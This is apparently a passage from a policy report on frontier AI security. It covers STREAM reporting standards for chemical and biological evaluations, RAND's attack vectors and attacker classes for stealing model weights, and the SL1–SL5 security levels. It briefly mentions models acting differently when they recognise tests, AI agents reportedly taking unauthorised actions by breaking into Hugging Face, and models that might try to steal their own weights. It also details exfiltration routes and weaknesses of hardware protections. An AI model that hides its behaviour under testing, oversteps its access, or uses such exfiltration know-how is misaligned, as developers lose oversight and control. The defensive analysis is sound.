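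Publishing the prompts helps readers judge how hard testers tried to get a model's best performance, and lets other testers try better prompts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) prints one from its chemical and biological tests, which tells the model to act as a highly skilled biologist helping a colleague and stresses that it must answer to the best of its abilities. To judge the whole effort, readers would also need to know about the tools and the number of attempts.

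Scores can be hard to interpret without a human baseline, a result from people who took the same test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro showed steady improvement in chemical and biological scores, but compared them only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of a virology test.

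A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of situations it takes to be real, but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, it will break the rules in only 2% of them. The developer will truthfully report 2%, but the rate for customers will be 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. The developer would have to make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or measure how often the model recognises them.

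### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to give readers enough information to spot many of these problems. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological dangers. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, human or other baselines, and how the developer interpreted the outcome.

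A grader gives one point if the report satisfies a criterion, half a point if it meets a stated minimum and nothing otherwise. Information published elsewhere doesn't count unless it also appears in the report. This rule saves readers from having to search other documents, but it can make a developer that spreads its results over several documents look more secretive than it is. *BioTIER* notes, for example, that Google covers the weapons-related risks of Gemini 3 Pro in a separate safety report.

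Developers lose no STREAM points for leaving out details that could help an attacker if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include its confirmation in the report. STREAM, too, rates only the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. For its best-documented test, the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23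 criteria, so each company could have improved its report by adopting reporting practices from the others.

One result in the o3 report illustrates the criteria. OpenAI tested o3's ability to find faults in laboratory procedures, using the Virology Capabilities Test built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The model scored 59%, the same as OpenAI's earlier model o1.

| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI reported for o3 | What a reader can conclude |
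|---|---|---|
| Format of the questions | Multiple choice with one correct answer | The model could gain marks by guessing |
| Human baseline | Given | The score has a point of comparison |
| Uncertainty in the score | No labelled confidence interval | A small real difference from o1 could be hidden by chance |
| Example question and answer | None | The difficulty is hard to judge |
| Full account of elicitation | None | More effort might have raised the score |
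| Results that would have changed the verdict | None stated concretely | It is unclear how much this test mattered |

SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A reader who saw only the tied scores would probably conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. Both models may have already been scoring near the most the easier format could reliably measure. The two rounds also used slightly different sets of questions, but this does not explain why a gap opened between the models, because both took the same test in each round.

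STREAM asks developers to report where they depart from a test's standard method. OpenAI could not have done so here, because SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report. STREAM also asks for results under alternative conditions. If OpenAI had also run a harder format, as it did for a different biology test in the same report, it could have discovered the improvement before release.

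## How model weights could be stolen

RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, asked security specialists how an attacker might copy a frontier model's weights and how likely each method was to work. Model cards are a much poorer guide to these methods than RAND's report.

### Why the weights are worth stealing

A developer builds a frontier model by buying computing, gathering data and working out better training methods, and the weights combine the results of all three. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival building an equivalent model would face similar costs and would also have to find the data and methods. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. The structure of the weights may reveal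 the architecture. In 2024 RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5,000 for a billion tokens (about 750 million words).

A thief can also use a stolen model without the developer's supervision. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic discovered that people were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. It could do so partly because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees, and it would not have that oversight of a stolen copy.

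The value of a stolen model to a thief depends on what it can do that a free one cannot. For some purposes, the difference may be small. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says its open-weight model Kimi K3 outperforms some leading closed models in certain categories, though it trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can leave with it memorized. Training data often comes from public sources. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with them don't need to copy them in full. RAND focused on weights for this reason as well as for their value.

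### Nine kinds of attack

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. It included a vector if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The first eight examples below are RAND's. The last is an allegation by US prosecutors, reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*.

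| Category (number of vectors) | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Makes a computer carry out the attacker's commands, often through a software flaw | Spies used four previously unknown flaws to infect the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Logs in as a legitimate user | An attacker entered Uber's systems in 2022 by deceiving staff |
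| Undermining access control (4) | Breaks or forges the checks that decide who gets in | Attackers breached DigiNotar, a company that vouched for websites' identities, and exposed hundreds of thousands of Iranians' Google accounts |
| Bypassing the security system (3) | Finds an unguarded copy or route | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Exploits the software that builds and runs models, or the models' answers | A malicious component in a test version of PyTorch, a common AI toolkit, extracted data from users' machines |
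| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Picks up information from isolated systems or from signals they leak | The CIA listened to an Egyptian cipher machine from an office below the embassy |
| Physical access (7) | Reaches the equipment in person | Attackers posing as night cleaners tampered with computers at a London bank |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Compromises a supplier to reach its customers | The SolarWinds hack reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and US government departments |
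| Human intelligence (5) | Recruits, pressures or plants a person | A Chinese company secretly paid a Google engineer who was copying confidential files |

None of these cases involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. They show that the methods work, in some cases against organisations that take security seriously, but most of the evidence comes from espionage, crime and ordinary software. They also show that strong security in one area cannot make up for weakness in another, since a company that fixes every software flaw can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten backup.

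### Five classes of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources they can devote to a single operation. For each class, it scores every attack vector from 1 to 5 by its chance of success. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The last column below counts the vectors that would probably work, those with a score of 4 or 5.

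| Class | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation | Vectors scored 4 or 5, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | 0 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far fewer resources but already have access | 13 |
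| OC4 | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | 18 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | 29 |

The count rises sharply at OC3, partly because that class combines organised criminals with employees and RAND scores each vector for whichever of them is better at it. Nine vectors, including armed break-ins and planting a job candidate, score 1 for every class below OC4 but higher for states. (RAND's text gives the number as eight, but its table shows nine.)

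RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score does not mean that the attacker will probably get them. A theft may take several steps. If it takes three, each with a score of 4, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of completing all three is between 0.6³ and 0.8³, or 22% to 51%. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a state made 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

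### How far to trust the scores

The scores are rough group judgements. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and four who had previously. The others came from government, the security industry and insider-threat research. RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate them, but most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors.

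The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and what weaker attackers can do. They disagreed more about what states can do and about methods outside everyday cybersecurity, such as physical entry, supply chain attacks and human spying. Opinions varied especially on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from by-products such as sound or power use, and on whether attackers can obtain unknown software flaws in large numbers. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers who would be hardest to stop. But the experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

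The method may also push some scores upwards. RAND reasonably disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done. But known attacks reveal scores that are too low much more easily than scores that are too high. The scores also assume an average technology company with widely available protections, so they overstate the risk to a better-defended laboratory. RAND nevertheless warns that its assessment may understate the threat, because states probably have methods that outside experts have not discovered.

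### AI as a hacking tool

AI has become much better at hacking since RAND set its scores in 2024. RAND marked seven attack vectors as ones that could change very rapidly: deceiving staff, cracking passwords and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the discovery of unknown software flaws, which it scored 1 for hobbyists, 2 for lone professionals and 4 for crime syndicates. Finding such flaws is one of the abilities behind OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra.

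RAND classes attackers by their staff, time and money. A lone hacker with a model like Astra would still belong to OC2 but could do work that used to require a team. The scores for the two lowest classes are therefore probably out of date for attacks on software.

How out of date this is depends on who can use models that are good at hacking. An attacker would have to get around the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their models, or use a less capable open-weight model. Stealing the weights of a model that is good at hacking would remove those controls, which gives attackers another reason to steal weights.

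Defenders can use AI as well. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers after safeguards on closed models misclassified some of the work as an attack and blocked it. AI probably makes less difference to physical attacks, because someone still has to enter the building.

### Losing a model's value without losing its weights

A rival can acquire much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors, but it produces a new set of weights, usually for a weaker model, and the rival has to pay for the training. Because the rival can collect the answers through the same interface as ordinary customers, a developer could secure its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value.

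RAND gave distillation a score of only 2 for crime syndicates and for standard state operations, but later accusations suggest it may be easier than that. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling their models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, claimed in July 2026 to have evidence that Moonshot had built its latest model with improper access to American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on "capabilities extracted from American models". China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly. The accusers are competitors and a rival government, so their claims need independent evidence, but RAND's score looks too low if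 those claims are even partly right.

Model extraction is closer to theft, because the attacker tries to work out the model's weights from its answers. Researchers have recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models through normal access. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could recover all of a model's weights this way, with views ranging from "very easy to obviously infeasible".

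Developers can also lose their research know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's approach to the techniques that improve AI systems and identified 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. Know-how is hard to guard because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival that steals know-how still has to train a model, but the know-how can help it build its next several models, whereas stolen weights are a finished model that does not improve with time.

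A model taking unauthorised actions on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, is a different problem from a person stealing its weights.

### The public record

RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which the weights of a leading model leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within weeks a copy was circulating online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model reportedly approaching GPT-4's performance had leaked, and he blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

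The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is compatible with RAND's count, because there is no sign that anyone broke into Meta's or Mistral's systems. In both cases the weights appear to have leaked through people who had permission to use them. Whether weights were stolen or leaked matters when assigning blame or deciding which defences failed, but the developer loses control of the model either way.

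The best-known insider cases involve secrets other than model weights. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* describes more than 500 files about the data centres that train and run Google's large models, but does not mention weights. Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded the files over a year, and that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance to hide his absence while he worked in China. According to HuffPost, Google discovered this when he transferred a batch of files from China. If the allegations are accurate, an insider copied sensitive files for a year before one of the world's largest technology companies noticed.

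The closest case since the International AI Safety Report's cut-off date also appears to involve information other than weights. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI had found the device on 30 September (AP, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*). Prosecutors say meetings in the room often covered confidential matters such as research and product plans (Engadget, *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*, 2026).

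These are allegations, and the criminal complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The FBI was still investigating when AP published its report. If prosecutors are right, he was trying to steal know-how, and protecting the files alone would not be enough to prevent that.

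The absence of a confirmed theft is reassuring about criminals who would publish or sell stolen weights, because they would be likely to attract attention. It is not reassuring about states, which can use the weights in secret. RAND reports that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

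Suppose someone puts the chance that a certain kind of attacker has stolen a frontier model's weights at 50% before looking at the public record. If such a theft would have become public 90% of the time, hearing of none lowers the chance to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. If it would have become public only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47%. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen and released a leading closed model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a highly capable state has secretly taken one.

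## Security levels and the measures that make them up

Stopping a hobbyist takes far less work than stopping an intelligence agency, so a developer has to decide which attackers it will try to stop. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level is likely to stop. The levels correspond to RAND's five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5. For each level, RAND also provides a "benchmark", a list of the minimum measures a system would need.

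### The five levels

| Level | Attackers it is likely to stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks | Encryption, access limits and logs, multi-factor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | OC2: most opportunistic attempts by professionals, including strong groups making low-priority attacks | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, hardware security keys, an outside penetration test |
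| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, narrow interfaces, two-person approval, an insider-threat programme, expert red teams, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | OC4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
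| SL5 | OC5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special tamper-proof hardware, armed guards, eight independent layers |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but uses weaker wording for SL5, which is a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" the strongest class.

Each benchmark includes all the measures in the ones below it, and some measures get stricter from level to level. At SL1, the company updates software on staff devices within two weeks of a release. At SL2, staff have seven days to install security updates, and at SL3 they have two days for critical ones. Each level is meant to stop certain attackers, and RAND generally placed a measure at the lowest level whose attackers had more than a minimal chance of using the method it blocks. RAND then adjusted the lists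 with experts.

SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore truthfully claim SL2 and still have little protection against an employee copying the weights.

### Encryption and central storage

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. A developer encrypts weights "at rest" (on disk), so that a stolen drive is useless, and "in transit", so that someone tapping a cable learns nothing. RAND asks for 128-bit keys at SL1 and 256-bit keys for stored weights at SL2. SL2 also requires the company to keep its keys in a dedicated management system. This matters more than the longer key, because trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about 11 trillion years, and attackers usually look for the key instead of guessing it.

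With this kind of encryption, a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so an attacker who controls the computer while the model is running may be able to read them from memory.

The number of copies matters because an attacker needs to steal only one. At SL2, researchers may copy weights to other servers if every copy meets the same rules and the company prevents or searches for stray copies. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines it shares with no other organisation, and employees cannot make another copy for convenience. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy, such as one for a new data centre.

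### Narrow interfaces to the weights

Researchers need to use the weights all day, but they can do most of their work without reading the files. At SL3, RAND therefore recommends removing direct read access, even for authorised staff, and suggests three substitutes.

Staff can use the model through functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, a function accepts text and returns the model's output. For fine-tuning, one function runs data forward through the model and another passes corrections back, and neither returns the weights. The review has to be thorough because a function can look harmless and still leak the whole model. If a function returns a single weight by its position, an engineer can call it repeatedly to copy every weight.

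Researchers who need to run their own code can do so on a server that limits how much data it sends back. One of RAND's examples limits the total to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. Another gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with a maximum of 50 accounts. The two examples differ greatly in how well they protect the weights, which depends on the combined limit across all accounts. Under the second, a single researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months.

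The third option is a room with no outside connections, where engineers can do anything with the weights but cannot carry electronic storage in or out. This limits theft because people can memorise or write down very little of a file that size.

### Approvals, insiders and outside testers

At SL3, RAND also allows at most 100 people to use output-limited access, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so a dishonest employee has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and an outside attacker has to take over two accounts. The rule fails if an emergency override lets one person skip the second approval.

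An insider-threat programme is meant to catch warning signs before a theft. The company checks the background of every employee, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and trains staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest, and better reporting might have stopped some of those thefts earlier. In the other cases, colleagues apparently had nothing to report, so the programme cannot replace limits on access.

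A red team is a group that the company pays to attack it. At SL2, an accredited outside firm must test the system before the company treats it as secure. At SL3, the outside team must be among the best available and have substantial funding. It also gets the system's design and code, and employee credentials so that it can act as an insider. These advantages make the test harsher than most real attacks by the same number of people. They also partly make up for the team having less time than a criminal group, which could spend weeks or months studying the system.

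The last major requirement at SL3 is two independent layers of defence. Each layer must hold even if the other fails completely, so a red team that breaks either one has found a failure of the whole system. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1%. If the attacker can defeat both by breaking a login system they share, the chance is still 10%. The number of layers a company reports therefore means little without evidence that they do not share a weakness. RAND raises the required number to four at SL4 and eight at SL5 because states can know of many undisclosed software flaws at once.

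### Isolated storage and special hardware at SL4

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software to enforce the most important rules. The developer keeps weights in a protected setup, which may be one machine or a whole data centre, with a few defined connections to the outside. Each connection passes through simple, specialised hardware that can request an answer from the model, or a training step if necessary, but cannot run arbitrary code.

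The developer also sends its monitoring logs through one-way hardware links, so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence. It waits at least 24 hours before applying changes to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the delay, someone who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight. Staff cannot bring phones or laptops near the setup.

### Limits on output

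Frontier model weights are far larger than secrets such as passwords, so a slow enough connection can make stealing them impractical even if nobody detects the theft. At SL4, the developer limits the connection's speed in hardware, for instance with low-capacity cables, so an attacker cannot raise the limit by taking over the software.

If a model's weights occupy 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, copying them out at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection, takes about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days, which gives the security team half a year to detect the theft. RAND's example for SL4 is much stricter, capping all output at 5% of the weights' size per year, or about 25 kilobits per second for this model.

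A thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Models often perform decently when each weight is rounded from the usual 16 bits to 4. Many designs also use different parts of the model for different inputs, so a quarter of the weights might still provide dangerous abilities. The table shows how much these shortcuts reduce the time a theft would take.

| Output limit | All 2 terabytes | Rounded to 4 bits (500 gigabytes) | A quarter of the rounded weights (125 gigabytes) |
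|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

RAND therefore advises developers setting the limit to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size. The limit also has to account for every site where the model runs. If a developer runs the model at 20 sites and sets the limit at 5% a year for each, an attacker inside all of them could take a different 5% from each and have the full set within a year.

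An output limit does not stop someone from walking out with a drive, so it works only alongside guards, searches and a ban on devices. It also does not prevent distillation, because it has to let the model's answers through. It gives little protection to small files, such as the code for a new training method, or to a future model that has dangerous abilities but takes up only a few gigabytes.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. They may disagree because a laboratory that uses its model only for internal research could accept a strict limit much more easily than one that serves customers. If a token of text takes about four bytes, 25 kilobits per second carries roughly 800 tokens per second, enough for 16 customers who each receive 50 tokens per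 second. Even 1 megabit per second would serve only about 625. Compressing the text would raise these numbers several times, but a service with millions of users would still need a far looser limit.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a model's weights while the model is running, which ordinary encryption does not. The chip contains a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the computer cannot read. This area generates its own key, and the developer encrypts the weights so that only that key can unlock them. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, runs only code that the developer has audited and signed, and releases only the model's response. An attacker who took over the rest of the computer would see the encrypted data and the model's responses, but not the decrypted weights.

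RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, but in 2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. The versions then available did not provide the protection against physical attacks that SL4 requires.

The security features of AI chips have improved, but gaps remain. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs do not aim to withstand physical attacks. It also describes how an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that leaks the weights. A chip that checks only whether each piece of code has a valid signature would allow this.

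### SL5 as RAND describes it

At SL5, the developer can keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, where several people review anything that leaves. RAND allows at most 50 gigabytes a month to leave such a network in any form, including discs and paper. Alternatively, the developer can place the weights inside a tamper-proof device that answers queries and performs limited fine-tuning but has no function for releasing them. Banks and internet authorities use similar devices, called hardware security modules, to protect small secret keys, but in 2024 RAND knew of none that could hold and run a large AI model.

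RAND expects developers to need both the isolated network and the devices. They could train a model on the network, load it into the devices there, and use the devices to serve customers. Other SL5 measures include armed guards, frequent inspection of equipment for hidden bugs, and a rule that nobody works alone with the weights. Developers must also build their own hardware and software or get them from extremely reliable sources, such as suppliers that national security agencies recommend.

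RAND said that SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from government security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and disagreed mostly about details at SL3. The levels are therefore least certain for the strongest attackers, as are RAND's attack scores.

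### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that wants AI laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It published version 0.1 of its standard, a preliminary draft, after months of work with security staff from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to change their designs.

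They assume an attacker from RAND's strongest class, OC5, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and whose model is worth more for internal work than for sale. They aim to protect the laboratory's research methods as well as its weights, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

The standard divides the network into "Weight Enclaves" and a larger isolated network around them. The enclaves contain the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, and each enclave must fit inside one physical site. Researchers, and AI models running experiments, can work more freely in the larger network. The requirements extend NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and fall into ten of its families.

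| Control family | Example from the draft |
|---|---|
| Access control | Two people authorise critical operations on weights |
| Configuration management | Only tested and signed software runs in an enclave |
| Identification and authentication | Chips prove their identity to each other before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | Every entrance has two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague |
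| Program management | Security, legal and personnel staff run a joint insider-threat programme |
| Personnel security | Five tiers of vetting, according to what each person can reach |
| System and services acquisition | Contracts with chip makers specify security features before the design is final |
| Supply chain risk management | Staff inspect hardware for tampering and counterfeit parts |
| System and communications protection | Hardware caps the data leaving an enclave; links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different makers |
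| System and information integrity | Chips refuse firmware and code without a valid signature |

The draft omits most of the ordinary controls that a secure organisation would need, which Thiergart and colleagues plan to map in later versions. It also sets no figure for the output cap and includes no measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to steal their own weights. Because it prohibits all outside connections, the facility it describes could be used for research but not to serve the public.

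The paper also lists unresolved questions, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, and whether even two encryption devices can protect a long-distance link from a capable state. If two devices are not enough, laboratories would have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several data centres.

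The draft is weaker than RAND's lower levels on at least one point. Under the draft, staff in the most sensitive jobs are screened again every 13 months, whereas RAND calls for screening every six months from SL3 upwards. More intensive monitoring between screenings may make up for the difference. But a company that followed the draft exactly could still fail RAND's SL3 benchmark on this measure, so the same security-level label can stand for different requirements in the two documents.

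### What developers cannot yet build

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society which work would do most for AI security. The specialists ranked confidential computing fourth, methods for auditing the security of AI companies seventh, a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, and ways of proving mathematically that a system cannot take certain actions, such as sending out its weights, ninth. Gekker and colleagues write that the field still has to "design and build" the module, two years after RAND recommended it.

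None of these four is on the specialists' list of the ten most cost-effective priorities. A project can be missing from that list because it is difficult or because others are already well under way with it. The list does include cheaper projects, such as specifications for expert red teams (second) and government-backed background checks for sensitive staff (tenth). A developer that wants better security soon would probably gain more from these than from waiting for new hardware, although they cannot replace the hardware at SL5.

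These three documents share contributors, so they should not count as three independent opinions. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both the RAND study and the agenda, and the draft standard acknowledges contributions from Gil Gekker, Omer Nevo and Vijay Bolina, who also co-wrote the agenda. Lahav, Gekker and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security audits to AI laboratories. Gekker and colleagues disclose that their recommendations could increase demand for Irregular's services, and independent reviewers saw that disclosure before assessing the paper.

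### What the measures cost

These measures would slow research. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work reads the weights directly, so RAND's SL3 rules would allow it only in an isolated room. At SL4, the common AI toolkits would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other code. A company would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers cannot write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so even a small change must be tested and signed first.

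Thiergart and colleagues try to limit this slowdown by letting experiments that do not need direct access to the weights run outside the enclave, with fewer checks. How much time this saves depends on the research. The enclave would barely slow down someone testing a new way of writing prompts, but someone examining individual weights would work inside it every day.

Experts have disagreed about limits on staff access more than about almost any other measure. Some told RAND that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces reduce the conflict, because researchers who can do the same work through a narrow function have less need for the weight files. Conflict over closer monitoring of staff is harder to reduce. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether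 employers can do this in California and Illinois, where privacy laws restrict it.

RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, so a company of 2,000 would need 100. At SL4, the team must also be able to overrule product managers and executives when a decision would weaken security.

Customers would notice the higher security levels. A developer might limit how quickly they can send requests, block questions that resemble distillation attempts, or add small random changes to some outputs. At SL5, RAND prioritizes weight security over keeping the service running. If a critical system failed and engineers could fix it only by connecting an outside device, the service would stay down. The developer would also have no backup method for recovering a lost key. This keeps thieves from exploiting a recovery system, but a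 mistake could destroy a copy of the weights.

These costs rise steeply. A company that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late to build it. The Task Force wants laboratories to spend years preparing buildings and hardware so that they can then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer therefore has to spend money before it knows whether its models will justify the protection.

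### Hard cases for the scale

Suppose a company has SL4 protection in its data centre and SL2 protection on its laptops. If anyone keeps weights on a laptop, the company does not meet SL2, which allows weights only on servers. If the laptops only send instructions to the data centre, the company's security level depends on what those instructions can do. For example, an attacker who takes over several laptops might use them to approve a change to the code that protects the weights.

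The laptops would then account for most of the risk. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of stealing the weights through the data centre in a given year and, independently, a 60% chance of stealing them through the laptops. Its overall chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.40, or 62%. Making the data centre perfectly secure would reduce that only to 60%. The company should not call itself SL4 unless its data centre can withstand an attacker who already controls the laptops. Even then, it would fall short of RAND's benchmark, which sets requirements for every device with sensitive access.

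A developer that uses a cloud partner does not control the building or the machines. An ordinary cloud service satisfies the data-centre requirements up to SL2. At SL3, the developer needs dedicated machines and a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, and any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. SL4 requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. RAND doubts that standard cloud services can meet SL4, though a more specialised service might.

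A security level applies jointly to the developer and the partner that hosts its model weights. If the developer has SL3 security and the partner has SL2, an attacker will target the partner. Confidential computing could eventually reduce how much the developer has to trust the partner, but current designs are weak against physical access to the chips, which the partner has.

A company may also claim a security level without having tested its defences. Under RAND's benchmarks, such a company cannot be above SL1, because SL2 and every higher level include an outside test. The levels are defined by which attackers a company can stop, and untested defences may be strong, but without a test neither the company nor anyone else has good grounds for the claim.

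Passing a test is limited evidence too. If a red team makes ten independent attempts and fails every time, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also applies only to attackers about as capable as the red team. No company can hire 1,000 people for several years to imitate a top state operation, so an SL5 claim will always depend partly on reasoning about the design. The draft SL5 standard lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

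### When laws and policies cite the levels

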